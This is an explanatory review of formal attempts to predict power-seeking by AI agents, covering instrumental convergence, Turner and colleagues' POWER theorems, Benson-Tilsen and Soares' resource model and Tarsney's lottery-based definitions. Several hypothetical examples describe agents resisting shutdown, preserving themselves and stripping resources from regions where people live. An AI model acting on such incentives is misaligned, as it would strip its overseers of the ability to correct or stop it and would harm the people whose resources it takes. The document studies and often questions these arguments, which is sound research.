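# Can Formal Definitions of Power Predict Power-Seeking by AI Agents?

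## What would it mean to predict an AI agent's behaviour from power alone?

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Money is an instrumental goal for most people, because it helps whether they want to sail round the world or raise five children. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for most final goals. Writers on AI risk argue that if nearly every final goal makes power useful, capable AI agents will tend to seek power, and people can predict this without knowing the agents' final goals.

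The argument matters in practice because someone deciding whether to release an artificial agent may not know what its goals are. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses "artificial agent" to mean roughly a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict how such a system will behave. If the designers are competent, one can ask what goal they meant to build in. If the system is a copy of a human mind, one can expect it to inherit human motives. If neither applies, one can look for instrumental reasons that hold across a wide range of possible goals. Bostrom expected this third method to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because an intelligent agent is more likely to recognise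 the reasons it has.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. For example, a very capable system's only final goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi. On this view, we can't infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence alone, which is why writers on instrumental convergence treat those goals as unknown.

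### From a list of drives to power

The informal case goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, or drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), illustrates these drives with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets people switch it off scores very badly by its own standard, and it will act to prevent that. It also has a use for more space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the example to money, which the robot could spend on chess books and tutors.

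Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and listed five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, for example, but filing one is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want. We can therefore predict with some confidence that a stranger will file, even if we know nothing about their ambitions.

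Tarsney observes that power plays little explicit part in either writer's early work. It later became a general term that could cover most of the list. An agent must survive to have any power to pursue its goals, and resources, information and greater intelligence all add to what it can bring about. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, accordingly defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their examples are money, which serves many purposes, and a physically restrained person, who can achieve few. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, then made power central to the argument for catastrophic risk. If people build agents far more intelligent than themselves and get the objectives wrong, he argued, those agents would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans.

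Replacing five goals with one would simplify prediction. In principle, a forecaster with a single definition of power could compare an agent's options and predict that it will take the one that gives it the most power. Whether this works depends on the definition, and the definitions come from two bodies of mathematics.

### The tools

Decision theory supplies the simpler set. Suppose an office sends a robot to fetch a drink, and the outcome can be tea, coffee or no drink. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much an agent values it. This robot's might assign 1 to coffee, 0.6 to tea and 0 to no drink. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 90 per cent chance of coffee and a 10 per cent chance of no drink. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, which here is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0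 = 0.9. An expected utility maximiser chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility.

A decision tree maps a sequence of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Here the robot starts in a corridor. One branch leads to a pantry, where the errand ends with tea. The other leads to a kitchen, where the robot can choose tea or coffee, but the kitchen door jams one time in ten, and then the errand ends with no drink. The pantry is worth 0.6 to the robot and the kitchen 0.9, so the robot heads for the kitchen. If its utility for tea were 0.95, the pantry would be the better choice.

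Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, describes the same sort of situation differently. The environment consists of states, such as "in the corridor" or "in the pantry", and the agent's actions move it between states. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, such as "from the corridor go to the pantry, and once there, stay". Since the agent may keep collecting reward forever, researchers usually discount the future by multiplying reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

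The discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, can change which policy is best even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose the pantry is one step from the corridor and gives the robot a reward of 0.6 for every step it spends there, while the kitchen is two steps away and gives a reward of 1 per step. Nowhere else gives a reward. With γ at 0.5, going to the pantry and staying there is worth 0.6 in total, and doing the same with the kitchen is worth 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 5.4 and 8.1, so going to the kitchen is better.

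Both descriptions so far assume that somebody knows the numbers. A forecaster who does not know them needs a goal distribution, which gives the probability that an agent of a given kind ends up with each possible final goal. Tarsney and others express complete ignorance with a symmetric goal distribution, which stays the same when the values of outcomes are swapped. If the robot's utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0 in some order, there are six ways to assign them to tea, coffee and no drink, and a symmetric distribution gives each way the same probability. Returning empty-handed is then as likely as coffee to be the robot's favourite outcome.

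Tarsney also requires that the distribution not rule out any region of possible utility functions in advance, and that it give probability zero to agents that value all outcomes equally, since such agents in effect have no goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosopher's critique of Bostrom's thesis, makes the stronger assumption that a forecaster who learns how an agent values some outcomes learns nothing about how it values the rest.

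A forecaster who knows nothing about what robots like can still make a prediction. Suppose someone repairs the kitchen door, so that the kitchen now offers everything the pantry offers, plus coffee. Leaving exact ties in value aside, half of all possible robots value coffee above tea, and they go to the kitchen. The other half prefer tea, which they can get in either room. If they choose between the rooms at random, as Tarsney assumes indifferent agents do, half of them also go to the kitchen. In total, three-quarters of all possible robots choose the kitchen.

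The symmetry, though, reflects the forecaster's ignorance rather than any finding about how real systems acquire goals. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument but concedes that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any particular alternative. Tarsney also says explicitly that he has given no argument that the goals of actual AI agents will be close to random.

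### Useful to have, likely to be pursued

Bostrom's official statement of the instrumental convergence thesis combines two claims. The first is that certain instrumental values would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and situations. The second, which he presents as following from the first ("implying"), is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those values. Only the second claim is a prediction, because the first is about what would be good for an agent to have.

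Gallow uses one example to object to the word "implying". Being a billionaire might well help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent must give up for it, how likely the attempt is to succeed, what happens if it fails, and what else the agent could do instead. The tax return looked like an easy prediction because filing takes little effort and the penalty for not filing is well known. Far fewer people try to get a billion dollars than file a tax return, even though the money would be useful for many more purposes.

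The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the same two claims but doubts the step between them for a different reason. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow's case depends on effort and the risk of failure. Thorstad removes both, and the conclusion still fails because agents can have several goals, some of which weigh against the means.

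People often say that an AI agent "will be incentivised" to gain resources or power. Gallow points out that this can mean either that resources or power would be useful to the agent, or that the agent will try to gain them. A speaker can defend the claim in the first sense and then use it as a forecast.

One reply is that superintelligent agents would face much lower costs than people do, and so would pursue things that people don't. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent does not want, so whoever assumes low costs has already assumed something about the agent's desires. That seems right for costs like lost time, but less convincing for the chance of failure, which depends on the agent's abilities as well as its desires. Bostrom put a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement in the special case of an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is placed to become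 the first superintelligence. He also wrote that an agent without cheap technology, or one facing rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources. These claims are more guarded than the "implying" in his thesis, but a forecaster would need to know a good deal about the agent's situation to apply them.

Predicting behaviour from usefulness also requires an assumption about how the agent chooses. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* makes this point against people who treat instrumental convergence as a fact about the space of possible plans. It argues that a useful plan harms nobody until some system selects it, so predicting bad outcomes requires a view of how AI systems tend to select plans. The formal work usually assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney does too, but calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and is sceptical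 of the popular argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must maximise expected utility.

### What a definition of power has to do

For power alone to predict behaviour, a definition must first rank the options an agent faces. The broken kitchen door shows how easily this can fail. When the door worked, the kitchen offered everything the pantry did and more, so almost any definition of power would have ranked it higher. Once the door may jam, only the pantry guarantees tea, and only the kitchen offers a chance of coffee. A definition that only checks whether one list of options contains the other cannot rank the two rooms. Most real choices are similar, because taking one path closes off something that another would have left open. A complete ranking, which compares every pair of situations, would remove this difficulty.

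The ranking must also be predictive, meaning that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower. Completeness is easy to achieve without this requirement. For example, any two rooms can be ranked by floor area, but that ranking would be little help in predicting what a robot will do. Tarsney proved that no definition of power can be both complete and predictive if it ignores how agents come by their goals.

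Finally, the prediction has to be strong enough to matter. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of instrumental convergence against Gallow, concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives an incentive, not a prediction. We can work out some magnitudes for the robot when the door jams one time in ten. Half of all possible robots prefer no drink to tea, so they go to the kitchen even though the door might jam. A third like tea best and go to the pantry. The remaining sixth like coffee best and no drink least, and they choose the kitchen if the utility gap between coffee and tea is more than a ninth of the gap between tea and no drink. From symmetry alone, we can conclude only that between a half and two thirds of robots will choose the kitchen. If each utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the figure is 65 per cent.

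How strong a prediction needs to be depends on its purpose. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, which is hard to dispute as a statement about stakes. Even odds are also what we would assign if we knew nothing about the agent's desires. Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between any two acts with different expected consequences, an agent with randomly sampled desires is equally likely to prefer either. A definition of power is therefore useful for prediction only if it improves on that baseline. The baseline drops when there are more than two acts, and Gallow is willing to call an act convergent, in a weak sense, if the agent's chance of choosing it from a menu of n is better than 1 in n. An act with a 15 per cent chance on a menu of ten would qualify, although the agent would probably choose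 a different one. Thorstad sets a far higher bar for arguments about existential risk: they must show that agents would pursue power even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney would most like a prediction between these two standards, namely the probability that an agent seeks power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. Calculating that probability would require well-motivated assumptions about where the agent's utility function comes from and what the attempt would put at risk.

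## What do the reinforcement-learning theorems about power prove?

To account for unknown goals, the 2021 version of Turner and colleagues' paper defines the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions. The paper writes this measure as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more POWER, and that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. They use "tend to" in an unusual sense, which affects how much these results help a forecaster.

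### From visit counts to POWER

The theorems are set in a finite Markov decision process, which is a reinforcement-learning environment with finitely many states and actions. The probability of moving to a given state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Turner and colleagues define the environment without a reward function so that they can vary the reward function while keeping the environment fixed.

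Suppose a robot in a corridor must either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or enter a room with three spots: a desk, a window and a shelf. It enters the room at the desk. Once inside, it can stay where it is or move to any other spot in one step, but it can't go back to the corridor.

What a policy brings about can be written as a list of discounted visit counts. Discounting applies to visits just as it does to rewards. With γ at 0.9, a robot that starts at the desk and stays there for ever makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits to the desk. One that moves to the window at once and stays there makes 1 visit to the desk and 9 to the window. The total is always 1/(1 − γ), so all a policy can do is shift visits from one state to another. (If actions have random results, the counts are expected visits.)

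A policy's value is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward. If the reward is 0.3 at the desk, 0.8 at the window and 0.5 at the shelf, staying at the desk has a value of 3 and moving to the window has a value of 7.5. No other policy does better, so the optimal value of being at the desk is 7.5.

A forecaster who doesn't know the rewards can take the average of this optimal value over a distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues begin with that average and find two faults in it. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. They subtract the current reward to remove the first fault and rescale to remove the second:

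POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the optimal value, R(s) is the reward of the current state s, and E is the average over the reward distribution. Excluding the current visit leaves 1/(1 − γ) − 1 = γ/(1 − γ) visits, and the factor in front divides the total by that number to give an average per future visit. For the robot at the desk, the average is (7.5 − 0.3)/9 = 0.8, which is the reward at the window.

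If each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a robot in shutdown gets only one draw, which averages 1/2. A robot at the desk can choose the best of three draws. The largest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so POWER is 3/4 at the desk and 1/2 at shutdown.

POWER depends on how much time an agent can spend in each state, as well as on how many states it can reach. One of the paper's examples has two rooms with two states each. In the first room, the agent can stay in either state. In the second, it can stay in the lower state but must leave the upper one right after entering it. With γ near 1 and uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 in the first room and about 0.58 at the lower state of the second, because an agent that prefers the upper state can spend only half its time there.

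In the corridor example, when γ is close to 1, the robot's total reward depends almost entirely on where it ends up. It can stay permanently in any of four states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal with probability about 1/4. A robot with a lower γ is less patient and chooses shutdown more often, because it must pass through the desk before reaching the window or the shelf. The exact probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/2 − γ/4, which gives 37.5 per cent when γ is 0.5.

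### What "most" means

All these figures use the uniform distribution. POWER takes a reward distribution as an input, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking. If a forecaster is certain that the robot gets a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, POWER is 1 at shutdown and 0 at the desk. Turner and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. POWER therefore takes goals into account, so Tarsney's impossibility result does not rule it out. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) counts the dependence on a distribution as a defect and builds a measure of human power that doesn't need one. It cites Thorstad and Tarsney as critics who think the theorems' conclusions come from the distribution.

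Turner and colleagues compare each distribution over reward functions with its permutations, so that their results hold for any distribution. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same rewards but changes which state gets which. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations.

A reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of five members, because the robot's environment has five states. If the reward is at the desk, the window or the shelf, the robot should enter the room. If it is at shutdown, the robot should shut down. If it is in the corridor, the choice makes no difference, because the robot leaves the corridor either way. Of the four placements that matter, entering the room is better in three. Distributions over reward functions have orbits too, since we can swap states in a distribution just as we can in a single reward function.

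A comparison holds for "most" distributions, in the paper's sense, when every orbit has at least as many members for which the first quantity is larger as members for which the second is larger. Ties count for neither side.

This condition is demanding in that it must hold for every orbit. No set of rewards, however peculiar, has rearrangements that mostly favour shutdown in the robot's corridor. But an even split also satisfies the condition, so "most" can mean exactly half. The condition also counts every member of an orbit equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Thorstad doubts that we can infer much about how any given agent will behave from facts about permuted rewards.

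### Why more options win the vote

Turner and colleagues compare how many options two states offer by comparing the visit counts an agent can achieve from each. They leave out any that are never uniquely best, such as those from moving between the window and the shelf for ever, which cannot beat staying at the better of the two. One state's options contain a copy of another's if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option at the second state into an option at the first. For example, the only option at shutdown is to stay there for ever. Swapping the names "shutdown" and "desk" turns this into staying at the desk for ever, which a robot at the desk can do. The robot can also settle at the window or the shelf, so the desk offers strictly more options than shutdown.

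The first main result is that if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward distributions, at every discount rate. If the first state also has an option outside that copy that is uniquely best for some rewards, it is false that the second state has at least as much POWER as the first for most reward distributions.

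The proof uses the same swap. It starts with any distribution under which shutdown has more POWER than the desk and exchanges the two states' roles. Staying at the desk is now as good as shutdown used to be, and vice versa, so the desk has more POWER. Swapping twice restores the original, so two different distributions can't become the same one after the swap. Each distribution that favours shutdown therefore has its own counterpart that favours the desk, so at least as many distributions favour the desk as favour shutdown.

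The second result applies this reasoning to choices between actions. Suppose the options that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, and the agent has no other way to reach the states involved. Then, for most reward distributions, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal. The robot's corridor meets both conditions, so entering the room tends to be optimal at every discount rate.

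The example's three-quarters majority for the room came from counting reward functions, but the theorem itself guarantees only that shutdown won't have a majority. Turner and colleagues expect stronger tendencies in more complex environments, where there are often many ways for power-seeking to be optimal and few ways for it not to be. They leave open whether a million suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. They also warn against chaining comparisons. Even if most distributions rank room A above room B, and most rank room B above shutdown, it doesn't follow that most rank all three in that order, because the two majorities may consist of different distributions.

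The theorem also requires the copy to be exact. Suppose that one time in a hundred, the door to the robot's room fails and the robot shuts down instead. The room is still the better choice for the same reward functions as before, since a small chance of shutdown is no worse than certain shutdown. But the theorem no longer applies, because relabelling outcomes cannot turn certain shutdown into a 99 per cent chance of one outcome and a 1 per cent chance of another. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to meet.

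A further theorem, which is easier to apply, covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless future (γ = 1). It compares only the places where an agent could end up. It implies that such agents tend not to settle in any given state if they have others to choose from. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to a "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. The theorem does not describe how an agent reaches its destination, so a robot that won't settle in the middle of a room may still pass through it. But an agent can't pass through shutdown, so avoiding it as a destination means avoiding it altogether, provided that the model represents shutdown as a single state.

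### More POWER can be the less likely choice

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which rewards are again uniform and independent and γ is 1. One action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER of only 2/3 but is optimal with probability 2/3.

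From the first state, the agent can reach every outcome available from the second, plus one more. But going to the first state is a detour for two thirds of reward functions, which makes the second action barely better for them. The first action is much better for the remaining third. POWER is an average, so these large gains count heavily, but the probability that an action is optimal depends only on the share of reward functions for which it is best.

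In this environment, POWER meets only one of the two requirements on a definition of power. It ranks every state once someone fixes a reward distribution and a discount rate, but the ranking isn't predictive, because the agent is less likely to choose the higher-ranked state. POWER meets both requirements at a fork where each action leads to its own separate set of final destinations and one set contains a copy of the other. There, the action that tends to seek more POWER also tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. That seems plausible for shutdown but is harder to judge for something like acquiring money, which people often do on the way to destinations they could have reached anyway.

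### What the theorems assume about the agent

The theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which one it is in. The agent's goal is defined by rewards attached to states and added up over time. A robot's goal of visiting the window before the shelf fits this description only if the states record where the robot has been. Tarsney names Turner and colleagues as the closest precedent for his work, but argues that results with such specific assumptions about goals and situations can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of both. He instead uses finite decision trees and lets the agent value the final outcomes in any way.

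The agent also acts optimally, so POWER can overstate what a real agent could achieve. You would win the lottery under some policy, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win it. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment that has five final states. The agent can reach two of them only by finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2. One that knows the three easy states can average 3/4, and one that knows all five can average 5/6. The hard-to-find states lie in the direction with more POWER, but an agent that knows only the easy ones does better going the other way. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of POWER that depends on the policies an agent knows.

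Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may not be even close to optimal. They replace optimality with a broader condition, retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's goal can change what it chooses.

The theorems cover a single agent and its own options. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. They conjecture, by extrapolation, that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad replies that an agent could equally seek POWER to be in the best position to save the whales. Turner and colleagues also caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

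### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

An older model does address what an agent might take from others, without using averages or votes. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its options in a region depend on the resources it allocates there, and its actions may consume or produce resources. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and follows the strategy that maximizes the sum of these utilities.

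Some strategies within a region return more resources than they use, as solar panels eventually return more energy than it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a strategy a cheap lunch. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without the extra resources. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than any difference the region's state could make to its utility. The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that the theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious.

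Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it for good and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight than others. If one region has no weight, and enough 0s remain elsewhere, the agent burns every bit in that region or all but one. If the region has some weight, the agent still leaves at most one 0 in it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that if people lived in that region, neither outcome would be likely to suit them.

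To make this prediction, a forecaster needs to know how much the agent cares about the region and whether it has a use for what it would gain, but does not need a distribution over goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that Earth would offer too little to justify the effort. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it contains about ten times that much energy.

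Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat it badly. He adds that the weights in the toy universe presumably come from human designers, who could give the human region a large one. Easily acquired resources would then flow into that region instead of out of it. This is a fair objection to treating a low weight as the default. However, a high weight would not be enough to protect the inhabitants, because the agent would still fill their region with 1s, whatever they would have preferred.

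## Can power be defined without knowing what the agent wants?

POWER is an average over reward functions, so a forecaster must choose a reward distribution before calculating it. Tarsney defines power without reference to goals. An agent's power depends only on how far it can change the probabilities of outcomes. He considers goals afterwards, when he works out whether agents with unknown goals would choose the more powerful position. Tarsney (2025) listed the paper on this framework as under review in his August CV.

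### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney's agents move through finite decision trees, like the one in which the robot chooses between the pantry and the kitchen. Each strategy available to an agent at a point in the tree produces a lottery over final outcomes. Tarsney compares two positions by comparing the sets of lotteries an agent can produce from them. The pantry offers one lottery, guaranteed tea. With its door repaired, the kitchen offers guaranteed tea, guaranteed coffee and every probabilistic mixture of the two, because the robot can choose between them at random.

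With three outcomes, we can draw these sets in a triangle whose corners stand for getting tea, coffee or no drink with certainty. Every other point is a lottery, and an outcome is more probable the closer the point lies to its corner. The centre gives each outcome a probability of one third. The pantry's set is just the tea corner, and the repaired kitchen's set is the whole side between tea and coffee. An agent that can reach two points can also reach every point on the straight line between them by randomising, so its set never has dents or holes.

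A utility function adds a direction to this picture. Lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, and these lines are all parallel. An expected utility maximiser chooses the point furthest across them in the direction of higher utility, so the value it puts on a region depends only on the furthest point it can reach there. Agents with different goals have different directions, and an agent has no direction only if it values all three outcomes equally.

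Tarsney's "random agent" gets its utility function from a goal distribution that meets the conditions described earlier: it is symmetric, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and almost never produces complete indifference. The distribution need not be uniform, and the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. A random agent maximises expected utility, chooses at random when options tie, and is certain that its goals will not change. An instrumental goal, in this framework, is a ranking of the positions an agent could move to. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence, according to what a random agent does when it must choose between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one:

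- A ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

The condition must hold for every goal distribution of the permitted kind. Weak convergence is therefore the same requirement as being a predictive ranking.

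### Inclusion and interiority

Tarsney's simplest definition is inclusion. One position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can produce every lottery from the first that it can from the second, and at least one more. In the triangle, the second position's region lies within the first's, though their edges may touch. The repaired kitchen gives the agent more power than the pantry because the pantry's region, the tea corner, is one end of the kitchen's region, the side between tea and coffee.

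Ranking by inclusion is strictly convergent. No agent does worse with the larger region, because it can still choose any lottery in the smaller one. To show that some agents do better, Tarsney picks a lottery that only the larger region contains. Since the smaller region has no dents, a straight line can separate it from that lottery. Some utility function has lines of equal expected utility parallel to this line, with utility rising towards the extra lottery. An agent with this utility function prefers the extra lottery to everything in the smaller region, and so does any agent whose utilities differ only slightly. The goal distribution gives this group of agents a positive probability.

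All other agents are indifferent between the two regions, and half of them choose the larger one. So the probability of choosing more power is one half plus half the share of agents that strictly prefer it. Half of all robots strictly prefer the repaired kitchen, which gives the three-quarters probability from earlier. Convergence is not absolute, because a robot that prefers tea to coffee has no reason to avoid the pantry.

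Interiority is stricter, because it requires the smaller region to lie inside the larger one with room to spare on every side. Suppose a faulty vending machine gives tea, coffee or nothing with equal probability, whatever the robot does. A service key would let the robot move 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. This would expand its options from the single point at the centre of the triangle to a small hexagon around that point. Every robot that isn't indifferent wants the key, even one that prefers to get nothing, because it can move probability from the outcome it likes least to the one it likes best.

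The general proof works the same way. An agent can take its favourite lottery in the smaller region and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The spare room guarantees that the new lottery is still in the larger region. Ranking by interiority is therefore absolutely convergent.

However, interiority rarely applies. Getting tea with certainty is a corner of the triangle, so no region can surround it. By this definition, even the best-equipped kitchen cannot rank above the pantry. Nor should it, because robots that like tea best have nothing to gain from more equipment. Likewise, no position can rank above one from which an agent can completely rule out some outcome.

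Absolute convergence also requires agents to care only about outcomes. Tarsney points out that an agent might have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, so a forecaster could not be certain that it would take the key. He thinks weaker forms of convergence could still hold, because a forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences has no reason to consider an aversion to power more likely than an attraction to it.

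### Relabelling the outcomes

Inclusion and interiority cannot be used to compare a room with only tea to a room with only coffee. Intuitively, neither room gives a robot more power. In everyday speech, "power" can also mean the ability to get what you want, so a coffee lover would have more power in the coffee room. But a forecaster who doesn't know what the agent wants can't use that sense. Tarsney therefore treats two positions as equally powerful if relabelling the outcomes turns one into the other. With three outcomes, relabelling means flipping or rotating the triangle onto itself, which moves a region without changing its size or shape.

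Tarsney's third definition, permuted inclusion, gives one position at least as much power as another if the first position's region contains a relabelled copy of the second's. He argues that this ranking is weakly convergent because, under a symmetric goal distribution, an agent is as likely to prefer a region to its relabelled copy as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the copy cannot make it less attractive.

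The argument works for flips, which swap two outcomes, but not for rotations. For example, one lottery gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee with 1/3 and nothing with 1/6, while another gives tea with probability 1/6, coffee with 1/2 and nothing with 1/3. A rotation that turns tea into coffee, coffee into nothing and nothing into tea converts the first lottery into the second, so permuted inclusion treats them as equally powerful. But if nearly every agent has one favourite outcome and places almost no value on the other two, and each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, about two thirds of agents will choose the second lottery because it gives higher chances of coffee and of nothing, whereas weak convergence would require an even split.

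Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only relabellings that swap states in pairs. Tarsney's result holds if we add the same restriction. But two swaps in a row can amount to a rotation, so we can no longer chain comparisons.

Even when a swap is enough, the position with strictly more power may be no more popular. Suppose one vending machine has a single button, which gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee with 1/3 and nothing with 1/6. A second machine has two buttons:

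| Button | Tea | Coffee | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping tea and coffee turns the first machine's single button into a copy of the second machine's left button. The second machine also has a right button, so it gives strictly more power. But every button leaves the robot with nothing one time in six, so only the choice between tea and coffee matters. Robots use the first machine if they prefer tea and the second if they prefer coffee, which splits them exactly evenly. The right button gives even more coffee than the left, so it benefits only robots that would have chosen the second machine anyway. This example, which is Tarsney's apart from the drinks, shows that permuted inclusion is not strictly convergent.

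His fourth definition, permuted interiority, restores strict convergence by requiring room to spare around the relabelled copy. Suppose the single button now gives tea with probability 0.8, coffee with 0.1 and nothing with 0.1, and a rival machine has three buttons:

| Button | Tea | Coffee | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

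The three buttons are the corners of a small triangle around the lottery (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which is what the single button would give if tea and coffee were swapped. The three-button machine therefore has more power by permuted interiority. A robot that cares only about tea will still use the single-button machine, where its chance of tea is 0.8 instead of at most 0.15, so convergence is not absolute. Tarsney reaches the same conclusion with a different example, in which one position offers a choice between two certain outcomes and the other offers a 50/50 lottery over two further outcomes. That example does not quite work, because the choice between two certainties is a line segment, which has no interior by his definition.

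The vending machines also show why convergence is strict. The half of robots that prefer coffee to tea all choose the three-button machine, and most of those that prefer tea choose the single button. But some robots that only slightly prefer tea to coffee badly want to avoid getting nothing, and they choose the three-button machine because its left button halves that risk. Others that only slightly prefer tea would most like to get nothing, and they choose it for its right button. These two groups bring the share of robots choosing the three-button machine above half.

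Tarsney proves that such agents exist in every case. He starts with a utility function for which the smaller region and its relabelled copy are equally good. The extra space around the copy makes the larger region strictly better for an agent with this function. The larger region is also better for agents with slightly different goals, including some that prefer the smaller region to its copy.

The advantage can be slight, though. If each utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, 52.4 per cent of robots choose the three-button machine. None of the four definitions ranks the pantry against the kitchen with the jammed door, even though symmetry alone ensures that at least half of the robots choose the kitchen. Tarsney notes that somewhat broader definitions would also be strictly convergent, but his later impossibility result means no such definition can rank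 every pair.

### Survival, information and resources

The definitions matter more if they cover the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. Tarsney argues that, with some idealisation, they cover survival, information and general-purpose resources.

An agent that no longer exists has no choices, so its region is a single point. Suppose that if the robot is destroyed, a colleague fetches the drink, and the result is tea with probability 0.5, coffee with 0.3 and nothing with 0.2. If a working robot could get the same probabilities by doing nothing, then by inclusion, survival gives it at least as much power as destruction. If it could also shift the probabilities in every direction, then by interiority, survival gives it more power, and every robot that isn't indifferent between the three outcomes prefers to survive.

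This assumes an idealised case in which doing nothing has the same effects as being destroyed. The colleague might wait for an idle robot but go straight to the kitchen if the robot is broken. Staying idle would then produce different probabilities, and the robot would have to act to reproduce the original ones. A capable robot might manage this, but survival alone does not guarantee it.

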